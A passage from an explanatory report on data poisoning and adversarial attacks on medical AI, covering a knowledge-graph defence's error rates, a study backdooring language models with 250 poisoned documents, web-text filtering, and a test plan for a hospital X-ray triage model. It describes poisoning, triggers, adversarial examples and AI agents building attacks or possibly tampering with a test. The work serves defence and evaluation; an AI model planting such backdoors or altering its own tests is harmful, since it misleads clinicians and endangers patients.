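The defence had a recall of 0.919, meaning that it flagged 91.9% of harmful passages. Its precision was 0.803, so 80.3% of flagged passages were harmful. The F1 score combines the two:

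F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.857.

Precision depends on how common harmful passages are in the test. Alber and colleagues also report that the defence classified 78.1% of passages correctly, and only one mix of harmful and harmless passages fits all these figures. For every 1,000 passages, it is roughly this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 657 | 58 | 715 |
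| Harmless | 161 | 124 | 285 |

The defence flagged 56% of the harmless test passages. About 71% of the test passages were harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 0.83, almost as high as the defence's.

Now suppose that only 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful. The defence flags 92 of them, along with about 5,590 of the 9,900 harmless answers. Only 1.6% of its flags are right, and doctors would see a warning on more than half of all answers. For half the flags to be right at the same recall, the defence could flag no more than about 1 in 107 harmless answers.

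A better model's harmless answers might match the graph more often than the small test models' answers did, but the false-alarm rate would still have to fall about sixtyfold.

### New drugs and misleading truths

Many false alarms occur because the graph lacks some true relations. By the same calculation, about 48% of individual harmless claims failed the check. When people rather than GPT-4 extracted the claims, about a third of the harmless ones still failed, so extraction errors explain only part of the problem. When the researchers took their test claims from the graph itself, the F1 score was 0.993.

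Another graph, the UMLS, did worse, recognising only about 11% of true, harmless relations. This large medical vocabulary, maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

New treatments will be missing from any graph until someone adds them. A true claim about a new drug therefore has no match, and the defence flags the answer. The software may also match the new drug to the most similar older one and check the claim against the wrong medicine.

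The rule for negative claims can let false ones through. The claim that aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke passes because the graph has no relation in which aspirin treats it. The false claim that a new drug does not treat its disease would also pass if the graph did not yet include that treatment. The defence is therefore likely to flag correct advice to use a new drug and miss false advice against it.

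An answer can also mislead without containing a false relation. Warfarin treats blood clots in the leg, so an answer that recommends it for such a clot would pass the graph check. If the patient is pregnant, the advice could harm the fetus, but the check examines general claims and not whether they suit the patient. It also can't detect a missing warning, because it examines only the claims an answer makes.

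Tian and Rizoiu found a similar problem when they trained models on posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires, but misleading posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson. When the researchers combined the misleading wording with the correct number, 58% of the models' responses claimed arson arrests, a false account that a check on the number alone would have missed. No responses made that claim when the wording was correct, even if the number was false.

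### 250 documents and a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to corrupt a larger model. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, generally using more text for the larger ones. The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

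With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, although these documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. It did not work reliably in any of the models with 100 documents. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

The pretraining trigger made the models useless for a request that contained it, but they wrote normally without it. The trigger did not make them give false medical advice. Anthropic states that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that usually turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

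The number 250 may not apply to medical falsehoods. Unlike a trigger, a false claim about a common drug competes with thousands of true articles, much as the hypothetical radiology insider's scans compete with correctly labelled ones. Specific medication names are among the rarest medical terms in the Pile, so falsehoods about little-known drugs probably need the fewest articles. Alber and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the text, so their results do not show whether the share or the number of poisoned articles matters.

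*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes about 800 backdoored models on which researchers can practise finding triggers. The defender has a model's weights but not its training data. A search for triggers would not find falsehoods like those Alber and colleagues planted, because they appear in answers to ordinary questions.

### Cleaning text from the web

In a hospital dataset such as the warfarin records, a pharmacist can check each flagged patient against the original chart. The text that Alber and colleagues used for their larger models is as long as about 175 million articles of 600 tokens each. One person reading an article a minute would need about 1,450 working years to finish it. The reader would also need to know the medicine, and most web pages have no chart to check against. Goh and colleagues call expert screening of such text impractical and prohibitively expensive.

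Automatic filters can also raise false alarms. A filter that caught all 2,000 false articles but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would delete about 1.75 million sound ones. Losing sound articles often does less harm than losing patient records, because a developer training on web text has far more data to spare than a hospital with only a few patients who have a rare condition.

Some developers already delete text on this scale to keep models from learning a subject. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses keywords to find documents that may contain knowledge useful for biological weapons, then has a small language model review them. The review used about 0.83% as much computation as training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. *DETER* (2026) describes a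 filter that removed 99% of medical documents by deleting a fifth of all tokens, but only 45% of the documents it deleted were medical. At a more balanced setting, 15% of the medical documents remained.

These filters select text by topic, regardless of whether it is true. A developer could use them to remove medical pages from open-web training data and rely on PubMed for medical knowledge. If the filter in *DETER* caught false articles at the same rate as other medical text, its strict setting would miss about 20 of the 2,000, and its balanced setting about 300. This approach would also remove many sound health pages written for patients, and PubMed contains mistakes too.

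Quality filters, which remove badly written or repetitive text, work well against crudely poisoned text. One filter classified every poisoned text in *Winter Soldier* (2025) as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise the texts.

Well-written falsehoods are harder to catch. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment on a web page would reach a training set. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages:

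- 3.4% of pages had comment sections.
- On those pages, 71.9% of planted comments remained after software extracted the text.
- Of these, 5.5% survived the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. The filters make the attack much more laborious, but they don't specifically detect poison, since only 7.2% of pages with genuine comments passed them. They score the whole page, so a false comment can pass along with a good article.

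Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed crude poison such as gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that showed no visible sign of poison and remained effective after all 11 data-level defences tested.

Developers can check the sources of their training text instead of judging every sentence. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to find text that strangers have added. Goh and colleagues recommend that developers document where their data came from and how they filtered it, so a hospital can verify this before using the model. For a model fine-tuned on patient notes, the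 documentation includes the notes' dates and the record systems that held them.

Developers also have a reason to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough computation, training on unfiltered Common Crawl works best. Its experiments measured how well models learn in general, however, and a developer who stopped filtering would lose any protection the filters gave against planted text.

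### Fine-tuning after the damage

Fine-tuning on clean examples can weaken what a model learned from poisoned data. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna, and measured how often the model preferred a statement favouring that company. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Poisoned share of tokens | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
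|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger model, although the examples had nothing to do with the planted claims.

Alber and colleagues had less success. Fine-tuning a poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers did not significantly reduce harmful answers. Neither did instructing a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, or giving it a relevant PubMed abstract with each question. The methods may still be useful, since the team had not trained the models to follow instructions, and a test on a few hundred passages can miss a moderate improvement. With 300 passages from each model, for example, a fall in harmful answers from 30% to 25% would not be statistically significant.

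Training on the correct facts may restore a model's answers but not the decisions based on them. Tian and Rizoiu replaced true statements about capitals with false ones, then retrained the poisoned models on the truth. When asked directly, the retrained models preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time. But in the game with eight cities, they led to the right pick only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Clean models that received the same extra training scored 88.4%, so the extra training alone did not cause the failure.

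The damage was much smaller when the false statements appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, with accuracy in the game at 82.7% after retraining. Poisoning on the web is closer to this case, because an attacker can add false articles but usually can't remove the true ones.

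## Testing a defence in a hospital

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far on public images, often with attacks they had chosen themselves. A hospital needs results for its own patients and equipment. For example, a hospital might use a model that reads chest X-rays and moves those with signs of serious disease to the front of the radiologists' queue.

The hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, each of a different patient, and 500 of them (5%) show serious disease. Without any defence, the model finds 450 of the 500, a sensitivity of 0.90. It leaves 8,550 of the 9,500 healthy patients in the ordinary queue, a specificity of 0.90. Radiologists eventually read every X-ray, so a patient the model misses is diagnosed late.

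### Stating the attacker's access and budget

Before anyone runs an attack, the hospital should write down what the attacker knows, what they can change and what they want. For the triage model, it might choose three attackers:

- a staff member who can replace images in the archive and see where each X-ray lands in the queue, with up to 500 attempts per patient
- someone who has bought the same product, extracted the model and worked out how the defence operates
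- a contributor of training data who can add 250 X-rays with false labels.

The staff member is the most realistic of these, and the buyer gives the worst case for altered X-rays. A sensible limit on pixel changes is 0.02, which was enough to defeat Finlayson's undefended models without a visible difference. The tester should also try shifting the image and changing its contrast, because a per-pixel limit covers neither.

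An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the attacker's aim. Chang and colleagues attacked BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to descriptions, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The attack failed on 5% of images when any wrong answer counted as success, but on 32% when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. A triage model has only two answers, so the tester should report attacks that make it miss disease separately from attacks that make it flag disease in healthy patients.

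The budget should also include the number of patients the attacker can reach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) that manufacturers describe how a device would withstand an attack that harms many patients at once. A staff member who alters images by hand might reach ten patients a year, while malicious software in the archive could reach every patient until somebody noticed. The FDA also warns that a fault may be acceptable when it occurs occasionally by chance but become serious when an attacker can trigger it continuously.

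### Attacking everything between the scanner and the queue

The tester should attack the whole system as the hospital will run it, including any image filter, every member of an ensemble, and the alarm for suspicious images. An attack fails if the altered X-ray fools the model but sets off the alarm. The lung-nodule ensemble looked robust until Levy and colleagues attacked all its members together.

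A weak attack makes any defence look good, so the tester needs to check the attack as well:

- With the defence switched off, the attack should fool the model nearly every time.
- A larger budget should never make the attack less successful. With no limit at all, it should always succeed, since the attacker could replace a diseased patient's X-ray with a healthy one.
- The attack should do more damage than random noise of the same size.
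- Running the attack for twice as many steps should make little difference. If the damage is still growing, the attack stopped too early.

Building an adaptive attack used to take a specialist, but AI agents can now do much of the work. Given the code of a defence, they can look for the step that hides the gradient, write a substitute for it, run the attack and revise it when it fails. The agents that broke into the MONAI Label server in 2026 did comparable work on ordinary software in about 11 minutes. No published test appears to measure how often agents succeed against medical defences.

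An agent's success is easy to verify, because a separate program can measure the change to each X-ray and run the altered copy through the unmodified system. The agent should have no access to that program, in case it changes an X-ray more than allowed or alters the test. A failure is harder to interpret, since the agent may have overlooked a weakness that a person or a later agent would find.

### Counting patients and fixing the cutoff

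In a real hospital, a patient in intensive care may have an X-ray every day. If the model tends to be right or wrong on all of a patient's X-rays, five of them provide little more evidence than one. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of X-rays by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of X-rays per patient and ρ is how strongly the results for one patient agree, from 0 to 1. If 500 diseased X-rays come from 100 patients with five each, and ρ is 0.6, the divisor is 3.4 and the 500 X-rays are worth about 147 independent ones. The X-rays of any one patient should also be either all in the training data or all in the test, because a model can learn to recognise individual patients.

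Testers should also count results under attack by patient, treating a patient as protected only if every attack in the test fails on that patient. Suppose three attacks each fool the model on a different 10% of diseased patients. An attacker who picks the best attack for each patient then succeeds on 30%.

The hospital should choose the cutoff score on a separate set of untouched X-rays and use the same cutoff for the whole test. Otherwise a tester could lower the cutoff to hide a loss of sensitivity. If the defence reduces sensitivity to 0.86, a lower cutoff might restore it to 0.90 but reduce specificity from 0.90 to 0.84. Another 570 healthy patients would then move up the queue.

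AUROC cannot replace this comparison, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. An attack that lowered every patient's score by the same amount would leave AUROC unchanged, even if every diseased patient fell below the cutoff. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance at each cutoff the hospital can choose and explain how users can tell which one is active.

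### Results with and without an attack

Suppose the test of the triage model gives these results. For the figures under attack, the tester tried to make the model miss the disease in every patient who had it and report it in every patient who didn't.

| | Original model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients found, untouched X-rays | 450 of 500 (0.90) | 430 of 500 (0.86) |
| Diseased patients found, under attack | 0 of 500 (0) | 350 of 500 (0.70) |
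| Healthy patients left in the ordinary queue, untouched X-rays | 8,550 of 9,500 (0.90) | 8,550 of 9,500 (0.90) |
| Healthy patients left in the ordinary queue, under attack | 0 of 9,500 (0) | 7,125 of 9,500 (0.75) |

The defended model misses 20 more patients a year even if nobody attacks, and those patients may not be spread evenly across diseases. Suppose 50 of the 500 diseased patients have a collapsed lung, and 12 of the 20 are among them. Sensitivity for collapsed lung then falls from 0.90 to 0.66, while sensitivity for the other diseases combined falls only to 0.88.

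The hospital should therefore repeat the table for each important disease and patient group. The FDA's draft guidance lists sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital site and equipment as suitable ways to divide the results. Estimates from small groups are imprecise. For example, detecting a collapsed lung in 33 of 50 patients who have one is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.78.

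Attacks take more computing than ordinary predictions, so testers often attack only a sample. Chang and colleagues used 100 images. If the defended triage model found 70 of 100 attacked patients, the true proportion could be from about 0.60 to 0.78.

### Abstentions, false alarms and delay

The table is for a system that answers for every X-ray. But a defence with an alarm or a close-vote rule will withhold some answers. If it withholds answers for 3% of untouched X-rays, radiologists have about 300 extra cases a year to review by hand. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours.

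Leaving these cases out of the results can hide a loss, as it did with the blank pixels in outlines. Suppose the 3% includes 15 diseased patients, and the defended model finds 86% of the remaining 485, or about 417. The sensitivity is then

- 0.86 if the tester leaves out the 15 patients,
- 0.83 if their X-rays wait in the ordinary queue, and
- 0.86 if a radiologist reviews them at once and finds the disease in all of them.

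An alarm might go off more often for diseased patients, whose X-rays look less typical. If 50 of the 300 withheld answers are for diseased patients and their X-rays wait, sensitivity falls to 0.77. The overall alarm rate is still 3%, so the hospital needs to measure the alarm rate separately for diseased and healthy patients.

For a triage model, the most direct measure of harm is the time between the scanner saving an X-ray and a radiologist opening it. The hospital should report this time separately for diseased patients, giving both the median and the slowest 5%. Manual review will usually cause more delay than computation. Even MedRDF's vote over 10,000 noisy copies took 3.8 seconds, whereas an X-ray flagged for review at night might wait until morning.

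An attacker may also try to cause delays. If they set off the alarm on every X-ray, the hospital loses its triage and goes back to reading X-rays in order of arrival. Chang and colleagues describe attacks that slow a model down or make it use more energy, but only 8.2% of the studies they surveyed dealt with keeping a model available. The test should therefore include an attack that tries to trigger as many alarms as possible.

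### How likely an attack has to be

Whether the defence finds more patients overall depends on how many the attacker reaches. Suppose the attacker hides disease in the X-rays of k diseased patients. The defended model finds 70% of them and the original finds none. Among the other 500 − k, the defended model finds 4% fewer. The defence's net gain for the year, in patients found, is

0.70k − 0.04 × (500 − k) = 0.74k − 20.

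This is positive when the attacker reaches at least 28 diseased patients. If such an attack happens only in some years, the hospital also has to count the 20 patients lost in each year without one. The defence finds more patients on average if the yearly chance of an attack is above the figure in the last column.

| What the attacker alters | Diseased patients affected | Net gain in a year with an attack | Chance needed to break even |
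|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chosen X-rays | 10 | −13 | Never worthwhile |
| Every X-ray for a month | 42 | 11 | 64% |
| Every X-ray for six months | 250 | 165 | 11% |
| Every X-ray for a year | 500 | 350 | 5% |

Nobody knows the real chance, because there are no known attacks on clinical models. Based on the table, this defence seems to make sense mainly against a long, undetected intrusion. If the scanner signs its images and the hospital checks the signatures, such an intrusion is much less likely to succeed, without reducing sensitivity.

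The calculation gives every missed patient equal weight. A hospital might decide that a deliberate attack on 10 patients is worse than 20 accidental delays, but it would then be choosing a defence that finds fewer patients overall.

### How many diseased patients the test needs

A hospital might accept a defence only if the test rules out a loss of five percentage points or more in sensitivity. Only diseased patients count towards this test, because sensitivity is the share of them that the model detects. In the best case, the defended model detects every diseased patient the original did, and 72 such patients are enough. If the defence really made the model miss 5% of the patients the original detects, the chance of seeing no misses among 72 would be only 2.5% (0.95⁷² ≈ 0.025).

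Usually each model finds some patients that the other misses. If both models read the same X-rays, the approximate number of diseased patients needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) / (0.05 − d)²,

where D is the share of diseased patients on whom the two models disagree and d is the true loss of sensitivity. The 1.96 keeps the chance of approving a defence with a five-point loss at 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives a defence with the smaller loss d an 80% chance of passing. The table assumes that the models disagree on 10% of diseased patients.

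| True loss of sensitivity | Diseased patients needed | Time to collect them at 500 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 314 | 7.5 months |
| 2 points | 869 | 1.7 years |
| 4 points | About 7,700 | 15 years |

The defence in the example loses four points, and the hospital could not realistically show that the loss is less than five. It would have to pool its data with other hospitals or accept a larger possible loss. Testing the defence separately for collapsed lung would take more than six years even if the defence caused no loss, because the hospital sees only 50 such patients a year.

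In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers justify their sample size and set the criteria for success before the study. It expects a statistically conclusive result for a patient group only if the manufacturer makes a claim about that group, but it recommends including a reasonable number of patients from every group.

### Running silently and retesting

Next, the hospital can run the defended model silently on each new X-ray, without showing the output to the clinicians treating the patient. Radiologists work as usual, and the hospital later compares their diagnoses with the model's outputs. A silent run of seven or eight months would provide the 314 diseased patients from the first row of the table.

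The people who establish the true diagnosis should not see the model's answer, since it might influence them. The hospital also has to record which version of the software processed each X-ray. The FDA's draft guidance recommends both precautions in studies of AI-enabled devices.

Silent running shows how the defence performs on ordinary X-rays, how often it raises an alarm and how long it takes, but not what happens under attack. To test that, the tester should attack copies of the X-rays on a separate machine, so that no altered image can enter a patient's record.

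Clinicians may respond to the output in unexpected ways. Radiologists who receive six false alarms a week may start to ignore the alarms. The draft guidance describes reader studies, in which clinicians interpret images with and without the device. A hospital could include altered copies in such a study to find out whether radiologists act on the alarms.

The count by patient group should continue after the launch. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from expert judgement rather than measurement, that poisoning would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months. They note that US and EU privacy law allows hospitals to analyse records across patients for security, but only with formal procedures and a documented legal reason.

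Any update can undo a defence, including a change to the image filter, the scanner's software or the cutoff. After each update, the tester has to make new adversarial examples for the new version, because the old ones were designed to fool the old model. The updated model may resist those and still fail against new ones. For a system that hasn't changed, the FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends retesting at regular intervals based on the risk, for example every year.

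The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer sets out future changes to an AI-enabled device and how it will test them. A hospital could ask whether those tests include an attack on the updated model.

### Ensembles: shared failures

If the triage system is an ensemble, the tester should count how many members miss each patient when an attack targets their combined output. Suppose the ensemble has three members, and each misses 100 of the 500 diseased patients. The table compares the case where the members fail independently with an example where they mostly miss the same patients.

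| Members that miss the patient | Patients, independent failures | Patients, shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 385 |
| One | 192 | 20 |
| Two | 48 | 5 |
| All three | 4 | 90 |

A majority vote misses 52 patients in the first case and 95 in the second, where the models share failures, so three models do only slightly better than one. Each model misses 100 patients in both cases, so their individual accuracies would not reveal the difference. The tester should repeat the count on untouched X-rays, in case all the models miss the same rare disease.

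### Smoothing: the certified radius beside clean sensitivity

For randomized smoothing, the hospital should report the certified radius together with the number of diseased patients the model finds, because a model that calls every X-ray normal could also have a large radius. For example, if the hospital tries three noise levels and wants a radius of at least 0.25, it should report both figures for each level.

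| Noise (σ) | Diseased patients found, of 500 | Found with a radius of at least 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | None |
| 0.12 | 440 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 430 | 300 |
| 0.50 | 350 | 290 |

The middle noise level is the best choice for this radius. The strongest level misses 80 more patients and certifies slightly fewer. The radius counts only for diseased patients the model finds, because a certificate for a wrong answer only guarantees that input changes within the radius won't correct it.

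The hospital also has to compare the radius with the attacker's budget. On an X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.02 gives an L2 size of about 20.5, or 82 times the radius of 0.25. The certificate would not cover the attack in the test plan, so the hospital would still have to run that attack on the smoothed model and report the model's sensitivity under it.

### Sanitization: poison kept and rare cases removed

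A hospital can test a training-data filter by adding poisoned images without telling whoever runs the filter which ones they are. Suppose the training set has 20,000 genuine X-rays, 100 of which show a rare disease, and the tester adds 200 poisoned ones. Suppose the filter then deletes 190 of the poisoned X-rays and 400 of the genuine ones.

The defence has caught 95% of the poisoned X-rays and deleted 2% of the genuine ones. But if 40 of the 400 deleted X-rays show the rare disease, the model has lost 40% of its examples of that disease. The ten remaining poisoned X-rays might still be enough to create a backdoor. The hospital can find out only by retraining the model and measuring the attack success rate.

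The tester should repeat this with no poison, to count false alarms. The tester should also repeat it with enough poison to make up half of a class, because filters that compare images within a class can fail at that level. Tamang's free software, aegis-scan, automates much of the work. It plants the poison, trains a model and runs the filters, and it uses the list of poisoned images only in the final scoring. Tamang's tests used a visible white square as the trigger, so a hospital would need to add less obvious ones.

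### What European law requires

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lives, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and tampering with pretrained components. They must also address feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning is influenced by its own biased outputs.

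Article 15 requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but does not explicitly require them to declare its accuracy under attack. It sets no minimum figures and prescribes no particular test, leaving these details to benchmarks and measurement methods whose development the Commission must encourage.

Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the technical standards. They distinguish robustness to natural changes, such as a different patient population, from robustness to deliberate ones. Article 15 covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in the next, so a developer would need evidence on both. A test with X-rays from a new scanner would not show how the model responds to an attack.

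None of this applies to medical devices yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the first formal amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* shows that these amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready.

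Article 15 might not apply in full even then. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amended Act allows secondary legislation to limit the Act's requirements where they overlap with those for particular products, such as medical devices. But according to Abtahi and colleagues, the EU's Medical Device Regulation doesn't specifically require adversarial testing either.

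### What the US regulator expects

In the United States, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity requirements for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA includes devices that could connect unintentionally, so a triage model on a hospital network would almost certainly qualify. When a manufacturer applies to market such a device, it must provide a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, show that it has processes to keep the device secure, and list the software components.

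The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, explains how to meet these obligations but is not binding. It recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the product. The test report should describe the testers' expertise and independence and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. A hospital could ask the manufacturer for this report and check whether the test covered the model or only the software around it.

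In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA deals with AI more directly and lists data poisoning and model evasion (attacks with adversarial examples) among the risks. It suggests that manufacturers clean and authenticate their data, check it with cryptographic hashes and consider adversarial training. They should also explain how they handle any loss of accuracy from adversarial training, which for the triage model would mean reporting the 20 patients. The FDA also suggests adversarial training against poisoning, although the method is designed for altered inputs and does not remove a backdoor.

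The minimum tests in the draft are penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds malformed inputs to the software. Fuzz testing can expose a program that crashes on a damaged file, but it is a poor way to find adversarial examples because random changes mostly cancel out. The stated minimum does not specifically require an adaptive attack on the model.

The guidance still appears to be a draft. An undated FDA agenda puts the final version on the agency's B-list, its second tier of planned guidance. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* on 2 October that AI guidance is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

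Abtahi and colleagues criticise the FDA's current approach for focusing on models that gradually become less accurate rather than on models under attack. They want regulators to require adversarial testing, including tests of resistance to poisoning, before a device reaches the market. They also propose continuous monitoring for signs of poisoning and a system for reporting suspected attacks.

### Sector guidance and common names for attacks

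The Cybersecurity Working Group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, which has more than 400 healthcare organisations as members, published guidance on AI in November 2025. Tamang reports that the group identifies model poisoning, data corruption and adversarial attacks as threats that need their own incident-response plans, and calls for AI-enabled devices that are secure by design. The guidance is not law. A US executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to make cybersecurity tools easier for rural hospitals to obtain, but it does not mention poisoning.

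Hospitals can compare tests more easily if they use the same names for attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives each technique a code. Tamang uses three of them for the white-square attack:

- AML.T0020 for poisoning the training data
- AML.T0059 for damaging the integrity of a dataset
- AML.T0018 for the backdoor in the trained model.

The NIST taxonomy adds the attacker's level of access, such as white-box or black-box. NIST's separate framework for managing AI risks divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing, and attacking the triage model to test it belongs under measuring. These labels do not describe an attack's strength, so a test report also has to give the attack budget and the number of attempts.

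### What published trials have to report

Hospitals may also look to published studies for evidence. But Chang and colleagues found in 2024 that neither TRIPOD, the reporting guideline for studies of prediction models, nor CONSORT-AI, the one for clinical trials of AI, required a security analysis.

That still appears to be true. TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 revision of TRIPOD, added fairness to its checklist but has no item on attacks. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, has an item on reporting any analysis of the model's errors, but none on testing for errors an attacker could cause. A report on a trial of the defended triage model could therefore give its sensitivity of 0.86, leave out the 0.70 under attack, and still follow both guidelines. Chang and colleagues suggest adding security evaluations to such guidelines.
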